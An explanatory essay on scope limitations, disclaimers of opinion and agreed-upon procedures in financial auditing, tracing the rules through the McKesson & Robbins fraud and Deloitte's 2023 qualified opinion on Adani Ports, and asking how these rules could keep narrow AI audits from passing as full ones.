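# Scope limitations and agreed-upon procedures in financial auditing, and their use for AI audits

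## What an audit opinion promises and what an auditor needs to give one

A financial audit is an independent accountant's examination of an organisation's financial statements, which comprise the balance sheet, income statement, cash flow statement and accompanying notes. It ends in a written opinion on whether the statements follow the applicable accounting rules. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence to support that opinion faces what is called a scope limitation and must report it. If the gap in the evidence is serious enough, the auditor gives no opinion.

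Accountants also take on smaller jobs called agreed-upon procedures engagements, in which the accountant agrees on specific checks with the client, performs them and reports the findings from each without giving an opinion. The rules for scope limitations and agreed-upon procedures both guard against mistaking a partial examination for a complete one. People who buy, sell and read audits of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can make the same mistake.

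### Management, auditor and users

Management runs the organisation and prepares the statements. The auditor examines them. The users are the people outside who make decisions with the statements in hand, such as shareholders, banks and suppliers. An audit exists to raise those users' confidence in the statements, according to the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 200*. (The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards many countries adopt.)

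Users need the help because they usually cannot inspect the books, and management often has a reason to make the figures look better than they are. *Completion and Reporting* (Morgan, 2022) works through an exam case for Irish accountancy students in which a customer of a company called Windsor is in administration and cannot pay the €785,000 it owes. Windsor's directors refuse to write off the debt because they are counting on a bank loan and the write-off would cut their €3.9 million profit by a fifth. The auditor has read the administrator's letter, but the bank has not and might well lend on the basis of the higher profit.

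The auditor can only fill this role if it is independent of the company and has access to the company's information and people. Before an audit starts, management has to acknowledge a duty to hand over all the relevant information it knows of, supply whatever else the auditor requests, and let the auditor talk to anyone in the organisation without restriction. The IAASB has no authority over management, so it makes this acknowledgement a condition of the auditor accepting the job. If management later goes back on it, the auditor cannot search the premises, but it can withhold the opinion that management wants.

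### How much confidence an audit gives

An auditor aims for reasonable assurance, which the IAASB defines as a high but not absolute level. Most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, so there is always some risk, called audit risk, that the auditor will approve statements containing an important error. Audit risk has two components. The first is the risk that the statements contained such an error before the audit, because the business is hard to account for or its internal controls failed to catch the mistake. The second is detection risk, the chance that the auditor's own tests miss the error. The auditor cannot change the first risk but can lower detection risk with more or better testing, and must continue until the overall risk is acceptably low. Auditors decide what is acceptably low by professional judgement rather than precise calculation.

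The opinion also covers less than many readers assume. It concerns whether the statements follow the accounting rules, and gives no assurance that the company will survive or that management runs it well. A company can collapse a year after a favourable opinion even if the auditor made no mistake.

### Audits, reviews and agreed-upon procedures

Accountants sell three kinds of engagement that outsiders easily confuse. The wording of the results differs a good deal, as these illustrative sentences show.

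| Engagement | Assurance | How the practitioner words the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit | Reasonable | "In our opinion, the statements present fairly, in all material respects, the company's financial position under the accounting standards." |
| Review | Limited | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statements do not present fairly, in all material respects, the company's financial position." |
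| Agreed-upon procedures | None | "We compared the recorded cost of 50 stock items with the latest purchase invoices. For 48 items the figures agreed; for two they differed, by €310 and €95." |

In a review, the practitioner mostly questions management and runs analytical procedures, which check whether the figures are consistent with each other and with expectations. IAASB's *At a Glance ISRE 2400 (Revised)* (2012), a staff summary of the standard for reviews, describes this as substantially less work than an audit, although a practitioner who notices something suspicious must follow it up. The Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants (ISCA) cautions that a review may not suit a bank or an insurer, where questions and analysis alone may leave too much risk.

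Somebody who had looked at almost nothing could truthfully write the double negative in the review sentence. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information, addresses this by requiring the practitioner to plan enough work to make limited assurance "meaningful", which it explains as likely to raise users' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount. That threshold is low and vague, but it does rule out a review based on almost no work.

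Agreed-upon procedures have no such minimum, because the practitioner offers no assurance. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) guide *Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* (2020) explains that the engaging party (whoever hires the practitioner) acknowledges that the procedures suit the purpose, and that readers then draw their own conclusions from the findings. The practitioner and the client agree on what to check, whereas in an audit or a review the practitioner decides this and may have to look further when something unexpected comes up. A client who knows where the problems are could therefore steer the checks elsewhere, and the report could still be entirely accurate.

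Two provisions in the IAASB's framework keep these engagements distinct. Under the first, a practitioner who has accepted one kind may not switch to a weaker kind without a reasonable justification, and failing to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance does not justify a switch to limited assurance. Without this provision, an auditor who lacked evidence could relabel the job as a limited assurance engagement. Under the second, practitioners should not use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in reports that give no assurance, or include any statement that a reader could reasonably take for an evidence-backed conclusion.

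All of this also applies beyond accounts. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), "audit" means reasonable assurance on past financial information, and "review" means limited assurance on it. Practitioners can give the same two levels of assurance on other subjects, and the IAASB's examples include greenhouse gas statements and the fitness for purpose of a software package.

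### Evidence and criteria

An auditor needs sufficient appropriate evidence. "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Riskier statements call for more evidence, and better evidence reduces the amount an auditor needs, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. The absence of information can also be evidence. For example, if management refuses to confirm something in writing, the IAASB expects the auditor to take the refusal into account.

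The auditor also needs criteria, the benchmarks for judging the subject. For financial statements these are accounting standards, which took decades to build and are available for readers of accounts to look up. For other subjects the practitioner may have to find or develop criteria. The IAASB asks that they be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Complete criteria leave out nothing that would affect the users' decisions. Reliable criteria lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances.

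The board uses customer satisfaction to show how much the choice of criteria matters. One company might measure it by the number of complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction, another by repeat purchases over the following three months, and the same business could look good on one measure and bad on the other. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify as criteria. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a practitioner cannot get around bad criteria by promising less. If a client asked an accountant for limited assurance that a product is "responsible", with no settled meaning for the word, the accountant would have to turn the job down or find something better to measure.

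### Materiality, pervasiveness and the types of opinion

A misstatement is material if its size or nature could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the statements. An auditor who finds only immaterial misstatements still gives an unmodified, or "clean", opinion.

Once a problem is material, the auditor has to decide whether it is also pervasive. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* gives three ways for a problem to qualify. Its effects may reach beyond specific items in the statements. They may stay within specific items that make up a substantial proportion of the statements. Or, where the problem lies in the explanatory disclosures, those disclosures may be fundamental to understanding the whole. The standard then combines this judgement with the nature of the problem:

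| Nature of the problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The statements contain a material misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not obtain sufficient appropriate evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Windsor belongs in the top left cell. The unpaid debt is material, at 20% of profit, but it affects only a few items, so Morgan concludes that the auditor should give a qualified opinion, that the statements are fair "except for" the effects of the debt. Morgan's other qualified opinion is for Bongo, a clothing retailer that lost its year-end stock records to a computer virus and had no back-up. The directors put the stock at €1.95 million, or 12.7% of profit, but have no documents to support the figure. The figure may be correct, so the auditor qualifies the opinion for the *possible* effects.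 Readers can tell from the word "possible" that the auditor lacked evidence rather than found an error.

When the problem is pervasive, the two rows lead to different opinions. In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are wrong, which takes as much evidence as a clean opinion. An auditor who issues a disclaimer gives no opinion on the accounts, because there was not enough evidence to support one. A disclaimer is neither a milder adverse opinion nor an accusation, although a reader may fairly wonder why the evidence was missing.

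The IAASB requires the wording of the report to reflect the difference. An auditor who disclaims for lack of evidence may write only that a client engaged the firm to audit the statements, not that the firm audited them. The same report may not include a clean opinion on part of the accounts, such as the cash balance, because that would contradict the disclaimer on the whole. Very rarely, an auditor disclaims despite having good evidence on each separate point, because several large uncertainties could interact in ways that nobody can work out.

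Being unable to perform a test is a scope limitation only if no other procedure gives the auditor enough evidence. The limitation may result from something outside anyone's control, such as a fire, from the timing of the work, or from management. The table applies whatever the cause, but if management imposed the limitation, the auditor must also take further steps, which can end in resignation.

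### Who writes the standards, and whom they bind

The IAASB writes standards for professional accountants worldwide, but each country gives them legal force separately. New Zealand's version, the External Reporting Board's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 200* (2011), is a legal instrument under the Financial Reporting Act. Ireland's accounting regulator, IAASA, issues its own edition and can change the text. Its *ISA 200* (2023) moves the warning that an audit gives no assurance about future viability from the international standard's explanatory notes to the opening paragraphs.

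In the United States, the auditing standards that apply depend on the type of client. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation created by Congress, oversees the audits of public companies and of brokers and dealers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It sets standards, subject to the Commission's approval, and inspects and disciplines audit firms. Its Rule 3200 requires registered firms and the people associated with them to follow those standards whenever they prepare an audit report. For other clients, mostly private companies and nonprofits, a board of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards, and the AICPA's code of conduct requires members who audit such clients to follow them.

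All these routes apply to accountants. They don't cover a software-testing company that sells what it calls an audit of an AI model, unless the company claims compliance with an assurance standard, which the standards do not require it to do. The IAASB allows competent practitioners from other professions to claim compliance if they meet ethics and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants.

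### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow examination to suggest that a product or organisation has passed a full audit. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares it to greenwashing, where a company takes credit for work it hasn't done. One of its examples is the outside assessment that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires when it settles a privacy case. These assessments measure the company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts ruled against several of its services. An accountant would recognise a problem with the criteria here, even if the assessor did every test honestly.

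This is easier in AI because "audit" has no fixed meaning there. Miranda Bogen, who started a governance lab at a civil society organisation, recalled in the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that one of the first questions people asked the lab was what an audit is. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that outside audits of AI need credible standards, and that the industry's own standards lack credibility.

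A standard may not be enough, though. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) studied five audits that forensic laboratories had published of software for interpreting DNA samples. Under the relevant US standard, a laboratory is meant to find where the software fails and restrict its use accordingly. All five audits could pass as compliant, but none set such restrictions. Jin and colleagues attribute this partly to requirements to "address" or "consider" a matter, which a laboratory can satisfy with little or no testing. Five audits are a small sample, but in *U.S. v. Anderson* the court counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results as evidence.

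Accountants have long faced the same temptations, and they responded with rules on what a practitioner may write after seeing too little evidence or after checking only what the client chose. Some proposals for AI take a similar approach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, calls for assurance levels that indicate how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer warrants. It is unclear whether the accountants' two rules could keep a narrow AI engagement from passing as a full audit, when the people doing the work may not be accountants and the criteria are often still unwritten.

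## McKesson & Robbins, 1938: skipped procedures and the origin of the disclaimer

American auditors' duty to disclaim an opinion grew out of a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. In the department where the fraud took place, the company's auditor, Price Waterhouse, neither inspected the inventory nor wrote to customers to ask what they owed. The 1937 accounts showed total assets of more than $87 million, but about $19 million of that did not exist, according to the findings that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reprinted in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968). The missing assets were $10 million of inventory, $9 million of receivables (money owed by customers) and $75,000 of cash.

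### How the fraud worked

The president, Frank Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who already had convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped him under assumed names. One was assistant treasurer, another ran shipping and warehousing at Bridgeport, Connecticut, and the third managed a set of dummy firms from outside the company.

The brothers invented a foreign trade in crude drugs. On paper, McKesson bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who kept them in their own warehouses. A sales agent, W. W. Smith & Company, then sold them abroad, and a Montreal bank, Manning & Company, paid the suppliers and collected from the customers. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were either fictitious or fronts for Coster. The customers were real companies, but they had done no such business with McKesson, so a letter asking them to confirm their debts would probably have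 ended the scheme.

Some real money also circulated. Over the years, about $24.8 million left McKesson for the fictitious trade, and all but $2.9 million came back, disguised as payments from customers or transfers from the bank. The cash records therefore looked healthy, and the SEC thought many auditors of the time relied far too much on checking cash. The rest of the paperwork was immaculate. Time's *ACCOUNTING* column reported that when the story broke, a Price Waterhouse man exclaimed that the crude drug department was "the best-run department in the business."

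### Why the auditors skipped both checks

Price Waterhouse tested the stock and the debts, but only against documents. According to a summary of their testimony by the American Institute of Accountants (1939), which later became the AICPA, the auditors compared the stock lists with the stock records and the prices with purchase invoices and trade journals. They also obtained certificates of quantity and condition from company officials. From 1935 they received forged letters, sent directly to their offices, in which the five Canadian suppliers supposedly confirmed the goods in their warehouses.

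Attending the stock count and writing to debtors were optional at the time. Accountants usually did them as extras by arrangement with the client, or when they thought a particular case needed them. Price Waterhouse and a large part of the profession held that auditors should check stock quantities from the records, while an equally authoritative group thought auditors should see the goods.

The auditors testified that they had discussed writing to debtors with Coster, who asked them not to. They hadn't thought it necessary anyway, because the foreign accounts showed large collections after the year end and W. W. Smith had guaranteed the accounts against losses of up to $900,000. That was a tenth of the fictitious debts, and the guarantor was a dummy. So Coster asked the auditors to skip a step they already considered unnecessary, which is not quite the same as overruling auditors who wanted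 evidence. Because the step was optional, they had no duty to mention its omission in their report.

Coster also had considerable control over the engagement. He or the comptroller appointed the auditors by letter near the end of each year, and most directors knew neither the terms of the engagement nor the contents of the detailed report, which went to Coster. The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours. According to the SEC, the auditors spent about 97% of their time on parts of the company where there was no fraud. They spent the other 3% on the two units with the fictitious trade, which held about 30% of the reported assets.

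In its defence, Price Waterhouse argued that no ordinary audit could be expected to catch a conspiracy led by a company's own president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of the extra work needed to guard against them. The SEC replied that more work of the same kind would have been useless, because auditors who checked every transaction would only have read more forged documents. The auditors needed evidence from outside the company's files, which the two skipped steps would have supplied.

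The SEC blamed the failure only partly on the missing steps. It found that the audits had substantially followed what the profession then regarded as mandatory, but that the auditors had lacked vigilance and curiosity, and had passed over many odd circumstances in 14 years of working for Coster's businesses. This limited what the reforms could achieve, because requiring more procedures doesn't make auditors more curious.

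### The profession's answer in 1939

The American Institute of Accountants acted before the SEC had published its conclusions. The Institute's council adopted a report, "Extensions of Auditing Procedure", on 9 May 1939, two weeks after the SEC's hearings closed. Members approved a modified version in September, and the Institute issued it in October as the first of its *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). Auditors were now normally to attend the stock count and write to debtors where "practicable and reasonable", if stock or receivables were a significant part of the accounts.

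The report's drafting committee admitted that businesses would have to pay more for audits, and proposed sampling to limit the cost. The auditor would decide how many inventory counts to attend and how many debtors to write to, and could do less where the company's own controls were good. For department stores, whose debtors were mostly households, the auditor could send letters that needed a reply only if the customer disputed the balance.

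Critics also doubted that accountants knew enough about goods to vouch for them. The directors of Schenley Distillers had this doubt about whiskey and, Time reported, hired consulting engineers to verify the company's $44 million of inventories. The Institute agreed that an auditor is not an appraiser. The company would still do the counting, and the auditor would watch, ask questions and perhaps call for test counts to judge whether management's figures were credible. The SEC added that discovering this fraud had not required a meticulous check. An auditor can notice that goods are missing without being able to judge their quality.

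The committee also doubted whether the profession could attend all the stock counts, because so many companies closed their books on 31 December. It encouraged companies to end their financial year in their quiet season and to maintain continuous stock records that an auditor could test at other times.

One weakness of the 1939 rules was that they still accepted a letter from an outside warehouse as evidence, although the auditor had to make further inquiries if the amount was significant. Price Waterhouse had been deceived by similar letters. From 1935 the fictitious drugs were supposedly in other firms' warehouses, and the auditors had letters from the suppliers saying so.

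### What to write when a step was missing

Once the two checks were normal procedure, the profession had to decide what an auditor should write after omitting one. The May version called for disclosure whenever an auditor had not carried out the new procedures. By September the committee had relaxed this rule because it thought such remarks cast "an unwarranted cloud" over sound accounts. If a step was impracticable and the auditor was satisfied by other means, the auditor no longer had to mention the omission. If the step was practicable and the auditor had skipped it, the auditor had to state a clear exception in the report. If the gap was serious enough to undermine the opinion, the auditor was not to give one.

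The Institute soon applied this to a case in which a client wanted its auditors to examine only the head office and rely on the company's internal auditors for the branches, where about 90% of sales originated. The percentages in the Institute's December 1939 statement imply that the stock and receivables at those branches were roughly 22% of total assets, about the same share as the fictitious assets at McKesson. The company was well managed and nobody suspected anything. Even so, the committee said the auditors should give no opinion at all, rather than describe the restriction and give a qualified opinion. It added that deciding how much to examine is the auditor's responsibility, which the client cannot share.

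A softer statement two months later dealt with auditors who had skipped the new steps, although they were practicable, but had satisfied themselves in other ways. Its model report disclosed that the auditors had omitted both steps "upon instructions of the company" and gave an opinion "subject to" that exception. A reader would learn that the client had blocked the two most important checks, and that the auditors still considered the accounts fair. Later American standard-setters abandoned this approach. Under a PCAOB standard that has since been superseded, "subject to" was too weak, and a qualification had to refer to the possible effects on the accounts rather than to the restriction itself. Significant restrictions by the client ordinarily led to a disclaimer.

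### The SEC's rule on certificates

The SEC published its findings in December 1940. It decided against prescribing detailed audit steps because the profession had already adopted the main ones. It concentrated on what the auditor's report, then commonly called a certificate, should disclose. It also proposed that auditors who failed to complete an engagement should still report what they had done and why they had stopped, and that the company should send this report to every shareholder.

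The resulting rule, Rule 2-02, came out on 5 February 1941 and took effect on 1 March. In reports filed with the SEC, the auditor now had to

- describe the scope of the audit, naming any normal procedure omitted for a significant item and giving the reason;
- state whether the audit met generally accepted auditing standards; and
- state whether the auditor had left out anything that he himself thought necessary.

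The SEC was stricter than the Institute about omitted steps. An auditor who had good reason to skip the stock count, and was satisfied by other evidence, still had to tell the reader. The SEC addressed the worry that such a disclosure would raise doubts by not counting it as an exception unless the auditor labelled it as one.

The Institute also objected to the rule making auditors state as a fact that they had met generally accepted standards. Nobody had defined those standards, so it argued that no one could honestly do this, and it wanted auditors to add "in our opinion." The SEC refused, on the grounds that people who offer themselves to the public as experts already imply that their work meets professional standards and should be willing to say so. The Institute was right about the missing definition, though, and in 1948 its members approved a short written list that gave "generally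 accepted standards" an official meaning.

In January 1942 the SEC made a wartime exception to the rule, allowing auditors to skip stock counts that would interrupt the production of war materials (*Accounting Series Releases*, 1956). The company had to explain the need in a letter, including how long a shutdown for counting would last. The auditor's certificate had to state how much of the normal work had been omitted and why, how much stock was involved, and what the auditor had done instead. If the substitute work was too weak to support an opinion, the auditor still could not give one.

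### Statement No. 23: give an opinion or disclaim one

Under the 1939 text, an auditor with too little evidence was to withhold the opinion, but had to explain this only "if appropriate". Some accountants therefore issued accounts on their own letterhead with no comment, or with the words "for management purposes only". Others described their work at length but never said whether it was enough for an opinion. A banker who saw the firm's name on such a document might assume that the firm had approved the figures.

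Statement No. 23, issued in December 1947, was meant to end this. Whenever accounts appeared on an accountant's stationery or in an accountant's report, the accountant was to say what examination, if any, had been made. The accountant was also to either give an opinion on the accounts as a whole or state that they could not give one, and why.

Many practitioners disliked it. Carey (1949), the Institute's executive director, sent members a committee report on the objections. Some accountants thought they would have to write a long explanation even when they had only typed up a client's accounts. Others were unsure whether they could still issue qualified reports, or detailed reports without an opinion. The Institute put off the vote for a year and revised the wording. A prominent warning on every page, such as "Prepared from the Books Without Audit", would now be enough for unaudited accounts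 presented without comment.

Members of the American Institute of Accountants adopted the amendment in November 1949. After that, an accountant whose name appeared with a set of accounts had to give an unqualified opinion, a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. The stated purpose was to show how much responsibility the accountant was taking. An accountant who omitted procedures had to explain what the omissions meant for the opinion as well as list them. The Institute placed that duty on the accountant, "not upon the reader of his report". I think this is the most important sentence in the ten years of argument, because a reader who sees "we did not confirm receivables" usually can't tell whether it matters.

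### Piecemeal opinions

The 1949 amendment still allowed an accountant who disclaimed an opinion on the accounts as a whole to comment on parts of them, as far as the work justified it. Accountants called the resulting approvals of single items piecemeal opinions. The argument for them was that an auditor might have examined the cash and the debts thoroughly before meeting an obstacle elsewhere, and some readers could use those results.

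*Piecemeal opinions* (1971), published by the Institute after it was renamed the AICPA, includes sample wording that shows the problem. The auditor disclaims an opinion because of a lawsuit and development costs that the company may never recover, then in the next sentence approves eleven items, including cash, inventories, long-term debt and sales. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the accounts had mostly passed.

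The committee warned that a piecemeal opinion must not overshadow or appear to contradict the disclaimer. It also noted that items in accounts depend on each other, so an auditor who cannot value the stock cannot vouch for the cost of sales, the profit or the tax either. It added that an error that is trivial for the whole company may be large for a single item, so approving the item alone usually takes more work than checking it as part of a full audit.

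The 1971 statement therefore prohibited piecemeal opinions in most cases where the client had restricted the work, for example by keeping the auditor away from the stock count. It made exceptions for reports that only management would see and for reports to the buyer and seller of a business who had both agreed to the limits. These readers would normally understand what was missing. Five of the committee's 21 members objected to the exceptions, and one of the five, Gustav Gomprecht, wanted to end piecemeal opinions altogether.

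The AICPA soon banned piecemeal opinions in *Reports on audited financial statements* (1974), as Gomprecht had wanted. A client who wanted an opinion on one item could still commission a separate report on it, which the AICPA covered in *Special reports* (1976).

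## Adani Ports, 2023: what an auditor must do when management refuses evidence

Today's auditing standards still ban piecemeal opinions. They also require an auditor who is refused evidence to ask management to reconsider, tell the board and look for other evidence before issuing the final report. If that fails and the gap in evidence is serious enough, the auditor should normally resign.

In May 2023 Deloitte's Indian firm qualified its opinion on Adani Ports and Special Economic Zone, whose ports handled nearly a quarter of India's cargo. Deloitte resigned in August. The case is a good test of the rule because people still disagree about why Deloitte left, and it is debatable whether Adani Ports' conduct counts as refusing evidence under the standard.

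### Restrictions before the audit starts, and requests to downgrade it

International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 210 covers restrictions that management proposes before the terms of an audit are agreed. If the auditor believes a restriction would lead to a disclaimer of opinion, the auditor may not accept the work as an audit unless the law requires it. Without this rule, a company could hire a well-known firm, keep it out of the main warehouse, and tell its bank for most of the year that the firm was auditing the accounts. The rule does not apply to milder restrictions that would lead only to a qualified opinion.

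Management may also ask partway through to replace the audit with an engagement that gives less assurance, such as a review. Under ISA 210, reasonable grounds for the change include the client no longer needing an audit, for instance because a lender has stopped requiring one, or having misunderstood what an audit involved. The standard's example of an unreasonable request is a client asking for a review to avoid a qualified opinion or a disclaimer when the auditor cannot get enough evidence about receivables. If the auditor refuses the change and management will not let the audit continue, the auditor must withdraw where the law allows and consider whether to inform the owners or a regulator.

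When the auditor does accept a change, the new report normally does not mention the original audit. Readers will not learn that an audit began, so they depend on the auditor having judged the client's reasons honestly.

### What the auditor does after a refusal

Once the audit is under way, paragraphs 11 to 14 of ISA 705 apply. They take effect when the auditor learns that management has imposed a limitation that will probably lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. The auditor then proceeds in this order:

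1. Ask management to remove the limitation.
2. If management refuses, tell those charged with governance (the people who oversee management, such as the board or its audit committee) and work out whether other procedures could supply the evidence.
3. If they cannot, and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, qualify the opinion.
4. If the possible effects are material and pervasive, withdraw from the audit. If withdrawal is impracticable or illegal, disclaim an opinion.

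Appealing to the board is only useful if the board is separate from management. When a firm's owners run it themselves, the auditor has nobody to appeal to, so the standard does not require that step.

An auditor who withdraws must first tell those charged with governance about any misstatements that would have changed the opinion. Without this duty, managers who feared a bad finding could withhold unrelated evidence, wait for the auditor to withdraw, and keep the finding from the board.

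The preference for withdrawal can disadvantage outside readers, because a resignation may leave them with no report at all, whereas a disclaimer tells them what evidence was missing and why. The IAASB partly addresses this by allowing an auditor who has nearly finished to complete as much of the audit as possible, issue a disclaimer that explains the limitation, and then withdraw. The law may also prevent an auditor from leaving early, as it sometimes does for auditors of public bodies.

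National regulators have added their own duties. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026) applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It keeps the same sequence of steps as the international text that took effect in 2016, but includes a reminder that auditors who leave an Irish company must notify the regulator and give their reason, generally within a month, even if they have nothing to report to shareholders or creditors.

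India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), went further in *Resignation of statutory auditors from listed entities and their material subsidiaries* (2019). It was concerned that auditors were citing reasons "such as pre-occupation" to leave listed companies before finishing the year's audit, which deprived investors of reliable information. An auditor who resigns within 45 days after the end of a quarter must now report on that quarter first. One who resigns later must also report on the next quarter, and one who has signed off the first three quarters must complete the year's audit.

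The auditor must also raise any complaint about missing information with the audit committee, and include an appropriate disclaimer in the report if the company does not provide the information. The company must publish the auditor's detailed reasons for resigning within 24 hours of receiving them. An Indian auditor can still resign, but has to put something on record first.

### A worked example

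Suppose a company has a profit of 8 million and total assets of 100 million, and its auditor sets materiality at 0.4 million, or 5% of profit. Management refuses to let the auditor attend the count of some of the company's inventory, and still refuses after the auditor goes to the board.

| Stock the auditor cannot count | Other evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | Insufficient | Qualified opinion |
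| 45 million | Insufficient | Withdrawal, or a disclaimer if the auditor cannot withdraw |
| Either amount | Sufficient | No change to the opinion |

The stock worth 1 million is two and a half times materiality. If none of it existed, the company would have overstated its profit by up to an eighth. That could influence a lender, but the problem would affect only a few items and 1% of the assets. The auditor can still vouch for the rest of the accounts, so gives an opinion "except for the possible effects" of the missing evidence.

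At 45 million, the stock makes up nearly half of the company's assets. An error of a fifth of that, 9 million, would turn the profit into a loss. Even if the uncertainty is confined to stock and the figures that depend on it, those figures are a substantial proportion of the statements, so the uncertainty is pervasive.

The last row depends on whether the auditor can check the stock another way. The auditor might count it later and work backwards through purchases and sales, or trace the goods to independent customers who later received and paid for them. If that works, there is no scope limitation, and the auditor can give a clean opinion. The 45 million would need much stronger evidence, and the auditor would have to remember how convincing the paperwork was at McKesson & Robbins.

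Even if the auditor can still give a clean opinion after management refuses access to a warehouse, the auditor may need to reassess the risk of fraud and decide whether to keep the client. Readers of the clean report will probably never learn of the refusal.

I chose amounts that give easy answers. Stock worth 15 million would be harder to judge, because it is almost twice the profit but only 15% of the assets, and the standard sets no percentage at which a proportion becomes substantial. An auditor who decides the problem is pervasive may have to give up the client, but can otherwise write a qualified opinion and stay. The auditor therefore has a reason to be lenient in borderline cases, where the judgement is hardest to check.

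### How the wording protects readers

A disclaimer could still mislead readers if the rest of the report looked like an ordinary audit report, so ISA 705 requires the auditor to change or remove much of the usual text. The auditor writes "engaged to audit" instead of "have audited" (paragraph 19), omits the statement that the evidence was sufficient, and shortens the description of an auditor's responsibilities to a few lines. Otherwise, a reader might think this auditor had done everything in the full description.

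Paragraph 15, the modern form of the ban on piecemeal opinions, still allows an auditor to disclaim an opinion on the year's profit and cash flows while approving the closing balance sheet. An auditor appointed after the start of the year may do this because they could not verify the opening stock. The ban does not apply because the auditor has not disclaimed an opinion on the statements as a whole.

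Many audit reports, especially those on listed companies, have a section on key audit matters, where the auditor describes the issues that needed the most attention. Paragraph 29 prohibits this section when the auditor disclaims an opinion, unless the law requires it. If an auditor disclaimed an opinion because of missing stock records and then described its revenue testing in detail, readers might infer that the revenue figure was sound. IAASA also prohibits a section on the other information published with the accounts, which the 2016 text did not mention. But Irish law often overrides both prohibitions. Auditors of public interest entities must still report certain key audit matters, and auditors of companies must still report on the directors' report.

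Like the later American standards, ISA 705 rules out the phrase "subject to" in qualified opinions. The auditor must also explain why the evidence was unavailable, so a reader should be able to tell whether it was lost in a fire, for example, or management refused to provide it. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must still describe any other problem that would have required a modified opinion, so management can't hide a known error by provoking a disclaimer over something else.

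### The American versions

AS 3105, the PCAOB's current standard, is stricter than ISA 705 because it keeps the older American rule that an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client significantly restricts the audit. An auditor who disclaims should also not list the procedures performed, because the list might overshadow the disclaimer. AU-C 705, the AICPA's standard for most other audits, follows the international steps closely, but it treats withdrawal and a disclaimer as alternatives, whereas ISA 705 puts withdrawal first.

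The SEC adds a sanction that auditors cannot impose. Its staff do not accept a report with a scope qualification as meeting Rule 2-02, the rule on auditors' reports. An American listed company that receives such a report has not properly filed audited accounts, and must resolve the problem or face the consequences of a deficient filing. This gives its managers a strong reason to hand over the evidence.

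India lets listed companies file accounts with a qualified opinion, as long as they also file a form on the qualification's impact. The form has one column for the reported figures and another for those figures adjusted for the qualification. Adani Ports entered the same numbers in both columns in 2023 because its auditor could not quantify the effect.

### What Deloitte asked for

On 24 January 2023 Hindenburg Research, an American short seller (a firm that profits when share prices fall), accused the Adani Group of fraud, stock manipulation and money laundering. It also alleged that the group had not properly disclosed its dealings with related parties, which are people or businesses connected to a company through control, influence or family. Accounting rules require companies to disclose these transactions because the terms may differ from those strangers would agree to. The group denied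 the allegations. India's Supreme Court set up an expert committee, and SEBI, the country's securities regulator, investigated.

Deloitte had audited Adani Ports since 2017. Its report of 30 May, which the company published in its *Outcome of Board Meeting held on 30th May, 2023* (2023), raised three matters.

The largest involved a construction contractor in the same group as a party named by Hindenburg. The contractor owed Adani Ports a net 3,750 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million), or about $453 million. More than half of this was security deposits that Adani Ports had paid to the contractor, including 254 crore paid at least a year earlier for projects that still had not started.

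Adani Ports also had financing transactions with other parties that Hindenburg named, all settled by the end of the financial year. Finally, it sold an unfinished container terminal in Myanmar to Solar Energy Limited, a company registered in Anguilla. The parties cut the price from $260 million to $30 million, and Adani Ports recorded a loss of 1,273 crore rupees.

Management told Deloitte that none of these parties was related to Adani Ports. Deloitte could see the payments and balances, but these did not show who owned or controlled the other companies. Deloitte asked for an independent external examination of Hindenburg's allegations, according to passages from its report quoted in Business Insider.

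Adani Ports declined an independent examination. It had done its own evaluation and had a memorandum from an outside law firm about the group's responses to Hindenburg. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Deloitte Flags Adani Port Transactions Citing Lack of Review* (2023), the company argued that such an examination would be inappropriate during the official investigations.

The company also gave a commercial explanation for each deal. It said it had worked with the contractor for more than a decade, the deposits secured capacity and lower costs, and the contractor had always returned them on time with interest. It also said a law firm had advised that the contractor was unrelated. It said US sanctions had made the Myanmar sale urgent, two independent valuers had reassessed the terminal, and it had found no other buyer.

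These explanations may all be true, but most came from management or from advisers that management had hired. Deloitte concluded that the company's evaluation was not sufficient appropriate evidence. The following month, India's audit regulator said that auditors considering possible fraud should use their own scepticism and need not be influenced by a legal opinion that the company provides, according to Outlook Business' *Adani Ports*.

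### Why a qualified opinion and not a disclaimer

Deloitte gave a qualified opinion on the full year, making an exception for the "possible effects" of these matters. It made the same exception in its limited-assurance review of the final quarter.

The amounts were clearly material, since the contractor's balance equaled 68% of the year's pre-tax profit. But the balance was only about 3% of total assets, which supports Deloitte's decision to treat the problem as not pervasive.

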